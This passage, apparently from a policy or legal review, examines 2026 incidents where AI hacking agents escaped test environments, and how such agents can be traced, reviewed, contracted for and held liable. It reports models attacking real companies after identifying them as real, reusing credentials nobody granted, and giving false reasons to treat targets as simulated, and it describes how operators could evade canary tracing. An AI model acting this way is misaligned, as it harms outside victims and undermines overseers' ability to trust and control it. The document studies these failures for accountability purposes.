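AISI's researchers found the same weakness when they rebuilt their July test as a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other providers' models gave similar results, though less prominently. The researchers warn that such justifications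 could make monitoring harder. Network logs can help because a destination address stays the same whether or not the model concludes that the target is simulated.

The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports Anthropic's claim that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately. That may well be true, but the alert came from AISI's own network monitoring. Either Anthropic's systems were not monitoring AISI's runs, or they produced no warning that anyone acted on. A provider's monitors protect an outside test only if the provider applies them to that test and the evaluator accepts that they may interrupt it.

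### Tracing an agent to an account

A system owner who notices an agent still has to find out who is running it. Chocron and colleagues propose a method that connects the victim's evidence with the provider's logs. Unlike a signed credential that identifies an agent, the method works without the cooperation of the agent or its operator.

Suppose an agent keeps sending abusive messages to a shop's support desk. The shop reports it to an authority, which could be the police, a platform's abuse team or another accountable body. The authority sends the agent a reply containing an invented reference number and records the time. The agent's harness passes the reply to the model, so the number appears in the model provider's logs. The authority then asks each participating provider to search its own logs for the number in the few minutes around that time, so the authority never sees other customers'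 text. The provider that finds the number can identify the session and the account, and it can warn the customer, suspend the account or release the details under legal process.

Chocron and colleagues call the planted signal a canary. If the operator is not trying to hide, an exact string such as a reference number is enough. In their tests with conversations and hacking exercises, a search recovered every such string that reached the model. Getting the string to the model is harder, because a harness may strip a web page down or have another model summarise it first. Visible text and filenames survived this processing better than hidden page data.

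An operator who wants to avoid detection can rewrite all incoming text before the model reads it, which destroys any exact string planted there. The authority can instead use properties of the content that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. It secretly selects several properties from a longer list and works them into what the agent will read. It uses several because any one property may be common, while the combination is less common. The provider runs a classifier over the sessions active at the time and counts a session as a match if it contains enough of the selected properties.

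The researchers tried this in three settings. They generated 200,000 synthetic conversations, took web pages from a public archive, and built 15 hacking challenges for an agent that ran on a small open model. With five properties planted, the classifier gave these results:

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
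|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible properties, but not which ones the authority selected, and changes every one it finds. This worked very well in conversations, where each property appears in only a few places. Planting nine properties instead of five made the method much more robust, and the provider still found 84.7% of marked conversations after targeted rewriting.

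Evasion also damages the agent's work, because the properties carry information the agent needs. With nine properties planted, targeted rewriting more than doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers in them. In the hacking exercises, the rewriting cut the share of challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17% in one set of runs and from 31% to 9% in another. An operator can instead discard inputs that contain too many of the listed properties, but in the settings tested this discarded about 43% to 84% of ordinary inputs.

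Even a low rate of false matches can flag many innocent sessions. If a provider had 10,000 unrelated sessions active during the search, a rate of 1.5% would produce 150 false matches, and the rate for web pages would produce more than 1,000. A stricter rule for conversations, which plants nine properties and requires six, lowers the rate to 0.2%. That would still produce 20 false matches, and the provider finds only 79% of the marked sessions. Chocron and colleagues present the result as a ranked list for people to review. The list would be a reasonable place to start an investigation but poor grounds for suspending an account automatically.

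The detection rates are also somewhat uncertain. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect, and the researchers did not control for length. They estimated the false-match rate for hacking from only 150 sessions. None of the tests used a commercial provider's live logs, which would contain much more varied activity.

The method has limits that better experiments would not remove. It cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on its own machines. It depends on an honest provider that keeps its logs, and on an authority that can place something where the agent will encounter it while still active. The provider account also may not identify the person who set the task. If a software company builds an agent for its customers on one provider account, the search leads to the company, which then has to search its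 own records.

The two victims who noticed nothing could not have asked anyone to plant a canary. Hugging Face had detected the attack and could have asked, but the search would have succeeded only if OpenAI had included its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions. Searching for exact strings might also help after an attack, because any text that an agent reads can serve as a canary if it is long and unique enough. A website that puts a random number in every response may therefore already have a canary in its records. The provider would need to have kept its logs until somebody discovered the break-in, which took about seven months in the January case.

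### METR's reviews

An outside reviewer with access to every party's records could combine the evidence, and METR has agreed to do this for Anthropic's four incidents. According to Anthropic, METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. Anthropic had earlier proposed letting METR also run the models involved.

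AISI said in August it intended to have METR review its incident too and was still working out the scope. As of early November 2026, METR does not appear to have published a review of either set of incidents. It has released other work on Anthropic, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the latest report is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

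The terms of those other reviews varied widely. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. In *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, Abdullahi (2026) reported much broader access in October.

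Giving a reviewer broad access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used broad access to review how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. If the incident review has similar terms, readers may learn what METR concluded without being able to check the evidence behind it.

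METR also depends on model providers for access to the unreleased models it tests, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the companies it reviews. That does not make its findings wrong, but it is a good reason for reviewers to state who could veto or edit a review.

Access to Anthropic's records may not be enough, either. Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention Irregular's network logs, which would help show when the connection was open and what passed through it. Transcripts can also be unreliable. METR spent six unpaid days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, not genuine records. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its four incidents, but an outside reviewer would need independent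 records to confirm that.

On 23 October, AISI (2026) published its findings on how failures in the model's behaviour had contributed to the AISI incident. Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day. The two organisations worked separately, which makes agreement between them more convincing than either account alone. But AISI had chosen the test's settings and Anthropic had trained the model, so each was partly investigating itself.

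## What contracts say about access and responsibility

A contract can require a company to report an incident or share its logs where no law does. It can also specify who configures the network and who pays when something goes wrong, but it binds only the parties who agreed to it. No agreement between Anthropic and Irregular could have authorised the attack on the real company with the matching name, or reduced that company's right to compensation, which depends on the law.

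The parties can still choose to give an outsider rights under their contract. A provider and an evaluator could promise each other that one of them will notify any stranger whose system an agent enters, and many legal systems would let the stranger enforce that promise if the parties intended that. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly let Anthropic's suppliers rely on the clauses that limit liability.

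The contracts between AI companies and their evaluators are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what Irregular had promised about its network or who would pay for a mistake. Providers do publish their terms for ordinary customers, which show how a provider divides responsibility when it writes the contract itself. An evaluator may have negotiated quite different terms.

### Terms for nine AI coding tools

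*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares the terms of nine AI coding tools, some of which can plan and carry out changes to a program with little supervision. The study started from an earlier survey of 90 systems, added tools from industry summaries, and kept those with public terms, which gave 14 documents. Two researchers read them independently and sorted the clauses by subject: ownership, responsibility and liability, use of data, and automated or delegated use. They discussed ambiguous ones until they agreed.

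The providers generally let users own the tool's output and make them responsible for checking it. GitHub, for example, requires Copilot users to ensure that the suggestions they use break no laws and infringe nobody's rights. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains also require an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs. A Cursor user must defend the company against claims arising from unauthorised use, violations of law or content the user submitted.

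Treude argues that these terms treat whatever an agent does as something the user did, however little the user supervised it. That works well for a tool that suggests a line of code and waits for a person to accept it, but less well for an agent that makes many changes alone, because the user is responsible for checking work that nobody has time to read. The study suggests assigning responsibility separately for starting a job, approving a plan, making the change and releasing it. In the earlier bug report example, this could separate the responsibility of the employee who set the task from that of the administrator who approved a token that could delete the repository.

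The pattern is clear, but the study has limited evidence for some of the nine providers. For Amazon's CodeWhisperer, it used only a 2023 service level agreement, a type of document that mostly concerns uptime, and the findings never quote it. For Anthropic, it used the consumer terms, although businesses that build agents on Claude accept different ones. The researchers had collected the documents by February 2026, before OpenAI added a section on agents.

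### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of customers

ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to terms, dates that addition to 30 September 2026. In the November version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the section covers OpenAI's autonomous agents, called "dots", and related features. Under these terms, users decide "what access, authority, and instructions" to give an agent and are responsible for the actions it takes for them. They must set appropriate limits, review what the agent does, and have permission to use any account or payment method they provide.

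A separate section makes users "solely responsible" for actions they take through apps that connect ChatGPT to other services. OpenAI may review or remove these apps but is not obliged to. Companies that supply the apps, including through MCP servers, must accept OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*. OpenAI therefore has one contract with the person who grants access and another with the company that provides the tool.

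A clause that makes users responsible for what their agents do is reasonable when a user deliberately gives an agent a payment card. It is harder to apply to an agent that finds an old cloud key in a configuration file, because the user never decided to grant that access. The clause would probably still cover what the agent did with the key.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and disclaim Anthropic's responsibility for third-party features the customer chooses to use. The consumer terms are more explicit. They define "Actions" to include software manipulation and system interactions, and make the user responsible for all of them. The user also promises to have the permissions needed for those actions, so a user who sends Claude into somebody else's system without permission breaks the contract. That promise gives Anthropic,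 but not the system's owner, a claim against the user.

The table compares these terms with the May 2025 version of the Services Agreement that OpenAI offers to businesses:

| Point | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, business | Anthropic, consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer is responsible for | All activity under its account | All activity under its account | All inputs and actions |
| Provider covers outsiders' claims about | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Nothing in the indemnity section |
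| Customer covers outsiders' claims about | Its applications, its content, and use that breaks the agreement | Its inputs, and use that breaks certain policies | Any use of the service, among other things |
| Usual cap on liability | 12 months' payments, for either party | 12 months' fees, for either party | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, for Anthropic only |
| Does the cap apply to indemnities? | No | No | It does not limit what the user owes |

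Suppose a software company builds an agent on Claude under the business terms, and the agent uses a key it found to enter a supplier's system. If the supplier sues the software company, Anthropic's indemnity does not cover the claim, because the claim does not concern intellectual property. If the supplier sues Anthropic, the software company may have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any judgment, because the software company's indemnity covers claims "related to" its inputs, and the agent's instructions are inputs. The liability cap would not limit this cost. The software company's indemnity does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement, so much would depend on how an arbitrator or court read these phrases.

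Customers get even less protection for products still in testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* exclude beta services from the company's indemnities and cap its liability for them at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. OpenAI also excludes beta services from its indemnities.

Two other clauses in the Anthropic document affect access more directly. For models it designates as "Covered Models", Anthropic may keep and review inputs and outputs, even if the customer had arranged for it to keep nothing. This preserves evidence that an investigation may need. Anthropic can also require customers to accept further terms before they join a trusted-access programme, which may offer restricted models or configurations. Those terms could include conditions on how a customer isolates a model, but customers see the terms only when they apply to the programme.

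### Rules of engagement

Security firms have long used contracts to control authorised break-ins. In a penetration test, a system's owner hires people to attack the system and report its weaknesses. The owner gives written permission, and the two sides agree on rules of engagement. A commentary on the 2026 incidents, published by the cybersecurity news outlet SC Media, lists the usual terms: targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions, notification if the tester comes across production data, and what happens to the evidence. The two sides also normally agree on whom to contact if something goes wrong.

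In a penetration test, the customer owns the systems at risk, so it has a strong reason to read the scope carefully. Outside tests of AI models are arranged differently. When Anthropic hired Irregular, Anthropic supplied the model that acted as the attacker, and Irregular supplied the targets. The people who would be harmed if the attack reached systems outside the test were not parties to the contract.

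The usual terms would have helped with some of the 2026 failures:

| Term | Where it could have helped | Where it would have fallen short |
|---|---|---|
| Targets and exclusions | Opus 4.7, which had no limit on where to look for the flag | AISI's agents, which left a written scope |
| Permitted credentials | GPT-5.6 Sol, which reused a token it found on GitHub | A found credential still works, whatever the rule |
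| Stop conditions | The internal research model, which kept searching after it lost its target | AISI's agents, whose target was still there |
| Contacts and deadlines | AISI, which told OpenAI six days after its alert | Break-ins that nobody had noticed |
| Promise of isolation | A provider seeking compensation afterwards | Irregular's network, which was open anyway |

A human tester reads the rules of engagement and can be fired or prosecuted for ignoring them, but a model is not a party to the contract and normally never sees it. A contract term therefore affects an agent only if somebody builds it into the prompt, the harness or the network. For example, a contract's list of targets would not have affected what Opus 4.7 did unless Anthropic had copied it into the prompt.

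Stop conditions seem most useful because a harness can enforce some of them without relying on the model. A rule that ended the run when the target disappeared would have stopped the internal research model, and probably the early version of Opus 4.6 in January. A rule to stop on reaching production data is harder to automate because the harness would have to tell real customer records from convincing fakes.

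In August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and how it sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions. These topics are close to those on the penetration tester's list. The promise suggests that OpenAI considered its existing arrangements inadequate, although it has not published which terms they lacked.

None of these terms corrects a false description of the test environment. The SC Media commentary points out that the usual controls depend on the environment behaving as both parties think it does. An open connection stays open even if the scope is correct. A contract can oblige somebody to check the network, and it can give the evaluator a reason to check by making it pay for mistakes. But a company as small as Irregular may be unable to pay for serious damage unless it has insurance.

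### A right to ask about past runs

The SC Media commentary proposes that customers be able to find out, months after a test, whether a fault discovered since affected their runs. The evaluator would have three duties.

The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run. Each record would include the version of the harness or environment, the network policy in effect, the targets, the model and its safeguards, whether customers shared the equipment, and where the evidence is kept. The evaluator would also have to notify a customer of any serious fault in equipment that the customer's runs had used, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. The customer could then ask the evaluator to check all of the customer's past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

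According to the commentary, most contracts require notice only when an incident affects the customer's own engagement. A wider duty, covering incidents in other customers' engagements, would have suited Irregular's customers because several of them used the same faulty environment. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted in August that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. With a right to such notice, Google could have asked about its May test as soon as Anthropic went public on 30 July. Irregular may have told Google privately by then, but neither company has published when Google found out.

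The right would not have prevented any of the break-ins, and its value depends on how accurate the records are. If Irregular had copied the intended setting into each record, every affected run would have been labeled "no internet access". The harness would instead have to test the connection and log the result. It would have to test from the target machines too, because two of Anthropic's models reached the internet through them. With accurate records, Anthropic could have started its search for the January incident with the runs that had an open connection.

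Storing the records would cost very little. Even at 10 kilobytes a run, records for all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review would take up about 1.4 gigabytes. Full transcripts and traffic logs are much larger, and an evaluator would need to keep at least some of them to establish what an affected run did. The main expense is probably the engineering to connect each run to the exact configuration it used. The commentary describes evaluators whose logs have expired, or whose testing team is separate from the team that maintains the harness. It argues that a contractual right would push them to fix these problems before a fault appears. That is plausible, but no evaluator appears to have tried the scheme.

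Confidentiality is a more serious problem because the customers compete with one another. A notice could list only the recipient's runs and describe the evaluator's own equipment, without naming the customer whose test revealed the fault. But so few companies train the most advanced models that the recipient might guess which customer it was. OpenAI's business agreement forbids either party to make public statements about the relationship without written permission. If evaluators have signed similar or stricter clauses, they would need an explicit exception for fault notices. Customers also cannot confirm that the evaluator checked every run properly, so an independent auditor might have to inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement.

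Irregular's turnaround of 48 to 72 hours is too short for anyone to fill in the records by hand. If a job has 3,000 simulations, one has to start every 58 to 86 seconds on average. Software can write records that quickly, so the short schedule doesn't justify skipping them. The records are needed because Irregular changes the parameters between experiments, and nobody could reliably reconstruct the settings later. The search through past runs can happen after the deadline, though by then the provider may have released the model based on faulty results.

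The right would also have to bind the provider. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. An evaluator that does not know exactly which model version or filters it received cannot record them. The provider would have to supply those details for each run and tell the evaluator if they later turned out to be wrong.

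Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice when an incident in a vendor's environment reaches the company's systems, including when the company has no contract with that vendor. Such a clause could help a victim that is a customer of the provider, but the owner of a small website usually has no agreement to add it to.

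## How the law assigns responsibility

A company that never agreed to a test has no contract to enforce when an agent breaks into its website, so it has to rely on the general law. Laws against hacking, the obvious place to start, mostly punish people for what they meant to do, and the people who ran the 2026 tests meant to attack simulated machines.

### Intent in the hacking statutes

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which is chiefly a criminal statute but also lets victims sue. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), an opinion from the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western United States), lists what a victim must prove under the Act's most commonly used part. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a "protected" computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information. Almost any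 machine connected to the internet counts as protected. The losses must also reach $5,000 within a year.

Other parts of the CFAA deal with damage. One applies to a person who recklessly causes damage, but only if that person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread much faster than he had planned and crashed computers around the country. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. Prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to get into computers he had no right to enter, not that he meant to do damage. By contrast, an evaluator that thinks it is attacking its own simulated machine does not intend to enter a computer without permission.

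The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is more explicit about what the defendant must know. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer do something, intending to access a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person doesn't need to have a particular computer in mind. Section 3 covers acts that impair a computer. Recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. The Act doesn't give victims a right to sue.

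Irregular believed that Opus 4.7 was attacking machines that Irregular owned and had a right to attack. According to the published accounts, Irregular did not intend to access anyone else's computer and did not know that the model was doing so. Anthropic was in the same position. The broad wording of section 1 doesn't help a prosecutor, because the defendant must still know that the access is unauthorised.

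A company's belief that everything was simulated can rule out the offence even if the belief was careless. However, US courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids confirming an obvious fact as knowing it. The belief also protects a company only while it lasts. If an employee reads a transcript, sees a real company's customer records and lets the run continue, their employer can no longer claim to hold that belief. Live monitoring therefore increases a company's legal risk under these statutes if nobody acts on what it shows.

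AISI's position differs slightly because it knew its agents were online. But it had authorised attacks only on its own simulated networks and had opened the connection for downloads. Knowing that an agent might misuse a connection is at most recklessness, and both statutes require intentional or knowing access.

The UK Act also makes it an offence to supply a program while believing that someone will probably use it for hacking crimes. A provider that gives an unfiltered model to a trusted evaluator would normally believe that such use is unlikely.

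Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and carried on. A human tester who did the same would be in serious legal trouble, but the CFAA applies to persons and companies, and Smith treats an agent as a tool, however advanced it is. Companies can be responsible for what their employees know, but no established rule attributes a model's written reasoning to the company running it. Judges also resolve real ambiguities in the CFAA in the defendant's favour because it is a criminal law.

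A serious intrusion can therefore happen without anyone having the required intent. That result is defensible for a law that can send people to prison, but it is harder on victims, because courts read the CFAA the same way in civil cases. The CFAA also expressly bars civil claims under it for negligent software design.

### When the user agrees and the website refuses

In ordinary business use, disputes are more often about permission than intent. A shopper may want an agent to use an account on a website that does not allow agents. Amazon sued Perplexity over this in November 2025, after telling the company more than once that its Comet browser agent was not allowed to use Amazon's store.

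Comet runs on the user's own computer. When a user asks it to find a product, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Comet did not disclose to Amazon that an agent was operating the browser. Disclosure would have let Amazon block it.

Amazon argued that Perplexity is the one accessing the store, because the agent acts autonomously and Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity compared Comet to an ordinary browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. It said that its computers never connected to Amazon's and that any intent behind the agent's actions belonged to the user.

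The trial judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of the store while the case continued, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. Smith concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the agent's help, and that Perplexity did not access it merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. California's hacking law covers anyone who knowingly "causes" unauthorised access, which sounds broader, but the judges reached the same result under it.

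According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the ruling means that a developer is not automatically responsible for an agent's activity, even if it built the agent and supplies instructions. That is a fair reading, but the word "automatically" matters, because the judges limited the decision to the evidence before them and left open whether a company could control an agent closely enough to be accessing a website itself. They also declined to say whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as negligence.

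The ruling leaves open whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. The trial judge had found that the user's permission was not enough, but the appeals court stopped at the earlier question of who had accessed the site and did not decide whose permission counts. A 2016 Ninth Circuit decision still favours websites on that point. The court held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to the messages.

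Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August decision remained in place.

The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the complaint accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the accusation is true, the new evidence could differ in the way the August ruling left open. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) described a hearing on 20 November at which the judge suggested that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's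 employees might be viable. On 1 December the judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let the claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). That decision lets Amazon try to prove those claims but does not mean they are true.

Amazon has also turned to contract law, which the Ninth Circuit expressly left available. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and showed users a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers have accepted. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says must respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use stored credentials without seeing them. Amazon was able to block Muse without winning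 a lawsuit, so in practice a website can still refuse access to an agent it can recognise.

For now, the law in the western United States is fairly close to what Zhang and Xu call user control, but only under the hacking laws. A developer doesn't violate those laws just because a user chooses its agent, and the website can still set terms for its users and block the agent.

Under this reasoning, a court could more easily find that the evaluator in an outside test accessed the victim's computer than that the model provider did. A provider that serves a model over an API looks somewhat like Perplexity, because it receives information and returns instructions without connecting to the victim, while the evaluator's own machines may send the attack. The victim would still have to prove intent.

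### Negligence by the provider, the evaluator and the deployer

Negligence does not require intent. A victim generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a foreseeable loss of a kind the law compensates. The rules vary in detail from place to place, and no court appears to have applied them to an outside test of an AI agent.

The argument for a duty is strongest against an evaluator, which creates the danger by running a hacking agent and usually controls the network that should contain it. A provider can say that it left containment to a specialist, but it also supplied the model that carried out the attack and removed the filters. A deployer chooses the agent, the task and the permissions, and courts and tribunals have been unreceptive to deployers that blame their software. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*,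 a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That dispute involved a customer, and a stranger whose website an agent attacked would find it harder to establish a duty.

The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle to a negligence claim than establishing a duty of care. US and English courts often refuse claims from people who had no prior relationship with the defendant and lost only money, even if the defendant was clearly careless. A company that paid investigators because an agent copied its records may have suffered no physical damage, and courts disagree on whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

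To establish causation, the victim usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. A closed network would have kept Opus 4.7 away from the real company, and the provider's filters would probably have stopped it too, so the open network and the disabled filters both seem to have been causes. But disabling the filters was part of the purpose of the test and may not have been careless in itself. The stronger argument against a provider is that it disabled them without confirming that the network was closed.

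A defendant might also argue that the model's own decision to attack broke the chain of causation. This argument is weak for a party that was supposed to isolate the model, because isolation is meant to guard against that decision.

Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable party would have known when it acted. Blycha and colleagues argue that, because of published incidents, any deployer should now know that agents can take unauthorised and irreversible actions. They add that a defendant has to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about, and cite a line of older cases, including *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). In that case, workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh, and an explosion that nobody could have predicted burned a boy. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there. On the same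 reasoning, an attack that escapes from a hacking exercise is a foreseeable kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted that Mythos 5 would publish a malicious package under a name it found in a fictional document.

| When the test ran | What was already public | Effect on a claim |
|---|---|---|
| January to early July 2026 (Irregular) | None of the July and August disclosures | Victim has to rely on what was known earlier |
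| 25 to 28 July (AISI) | OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, and AISI's own findings on cheating | Hard for the evaluator to call the risk unforeseeable |
| After 4 August | Accounts of one network left open by mistake and another opened deliberately | Hard to defend a failure to check the connection |

A victim could argue that an attack was foreseeable in April because Irregular and Anthropic both intended the models to be offline, and the reason to keep a hacking agent offline is that it might attack somebody. This is a better argument than one based on the late July disclosures, which cannot show what either company should have known in April. The disclosures therefore changed what counts as reasonable care more than what was foreseeable. Before them, an evaluator could perhaps say that it was normal to trust a network setting, but afterwards it knew that such a setting could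 be wrong for months.

The disclosures are less informative about ordinary deployments, because most of the agents involved had hacking tasks and no filters. A company whose customer-service agent finds an old cloud key can therefore argue that its situation was different. A victim could reply that several of the disclosures describe agents using credentials nobody had granted them, and that the company had left a credential where its agent could find it.

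### Who was best placed to prevent the harm

Many lawyers and economists think that liability should fall on the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, an idea Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The US judge Learned Hand set out a related test for carelessness in 1947, under which a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

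Suppose there is a 2% chance that an evaluator has left its network open by mistake. If it has, and the filters are off, there is a 10% chance that the agent breaks into an outside system and causes a loss of $1 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.10 × $1,000,000, or $2,000 per test. Checking the connection from every machine would cost the evaluator $200. Keeping the filters on would cost the provider $50,000 by making the results useless. On these invented figures, the evaluator should check the network, and the provider is right to remove the filters.

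But the provider could also check the connection, perhaps for $300, by having its harness request a public web page. Because the evaluator's check costs only $200, it would still make sense to have the evaluator pay for all the harm, as long as it can afford to. If it could lose only $50,000 before going bankrupt, its own expected loss would be 0.002 × $50,000, or $100, which is less than the check costs, so it would have no financial reason to check. This is a concern with a company as small as Irregular.

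Splitting the loss equally can discourage worthwhile checks. Each party would expect to lose $1,000, which is enough to justify a $200 or $300 check, although each might hope the other would do it. If a proper check cost $1,500, neither would have a financial reason to do it, even though it would prevent $2,000 of expected harm.

Negligence law can set a separate standard for each party. The evaluator would have to test the network, and the provider would have to see the result before supplying an unfiltered model. In many places, a victim can collect full damages from either careless party, which then has to recover the other's share. This protects the victim if the evaluator runs out of money and gives the provider a reason to choose its evaluators carefully.

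The principle is easier to apply to AISI's test, because AISI knew about both settings and could have changed either. The provider is usually best placed to correct a model's own tendencies. Anthropic, for example, could have corrected the gap in Mythos 5's training for every evaluator and customer at once.

Burgess would instead place responsibility on whoever acts on a model's output. Under his theory, that is the operator of the harness, even when someone else could have prevented the harm at much lower cost. But he accepts that negligent policies could shift the balance of blame.

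Lawmakers could go further and make the party that deploys an agent liable for harm the agent causes, even if that party was careful. Blycha and colleagues call this an open question and warn that companies may avoid agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk. Their concern about insurance is reasonable, although they have their own system to promote.

### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties in advance and mostly leaves compensation to other laws. It distinguishes between the provider of a general-purpose model, such as Claude or GPT, the provider of an AI system built on such a model, and the deployer of that system. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. An agent that answers ordinary customer emails would not normally be high-risk.

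The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month.

| Party | Main duties that bear on agents | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform companies that build on it; for the most capable models, also assess serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | August 2025 for new models |
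| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, and build in logging, human oversight and security | 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | Same dates |
| Supplier of a component or tool | Agree in writing on the information and technical access the system's provider needs | Same dates |

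Under Article 25, a company can become an AI system's provider by changing the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a software company that buys a general-purpose office agent and uses it to rank job applicants takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The article also requires a business that supplies a tool for the agent, such as a connection to a database of applicants, to have a written agreement with the new provider. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

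This addresses the problem of divided control more directly than the hacking laws do, because it requires the parties to exchange information before anything goes wrong. It still would not have required Anthropic and Irregular to compare their settings, because a hacking exercise is not a high-risk system and Irregular was not supplying a component for one. The Act also has no separate role for an evaluator.

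Article 2(8) of the Act may also exclude most of the outside tests, because it exempts research, testing or development done before a model or system goes on the market. This exclusion fits Meta's prerelease version of Muse Spark 1.1 fairly well. It fits poorly when customers can already use the model, although a provider might argue that a copy without filters is a different, unreleased product.

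The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines narrowly as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Irregular's tests were supposed to be simulated, and they measured hacking ability. AISI's live connection was deliberate, but AISI was not checking whether a product met EU rules either. On a literal reading, a test that reaches real companies and harms people can fall outside the definition. A regulator might read it more broadly because it is meant to protect outsiders.

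Even excluded tests must comply with other EU law, including data protection law, which may matter more to a person whose chat history a model has read. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective software without proof of carelessness, but it covers only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a hacked company could not, and individuals cannot claim for the loss of data used for professional purposes.

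### Lawsuits and investigations

The main public case over escaped agents concerns OpenAI's own testing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026, mainly over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* lists the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants and notes that no court has tested the allegations.

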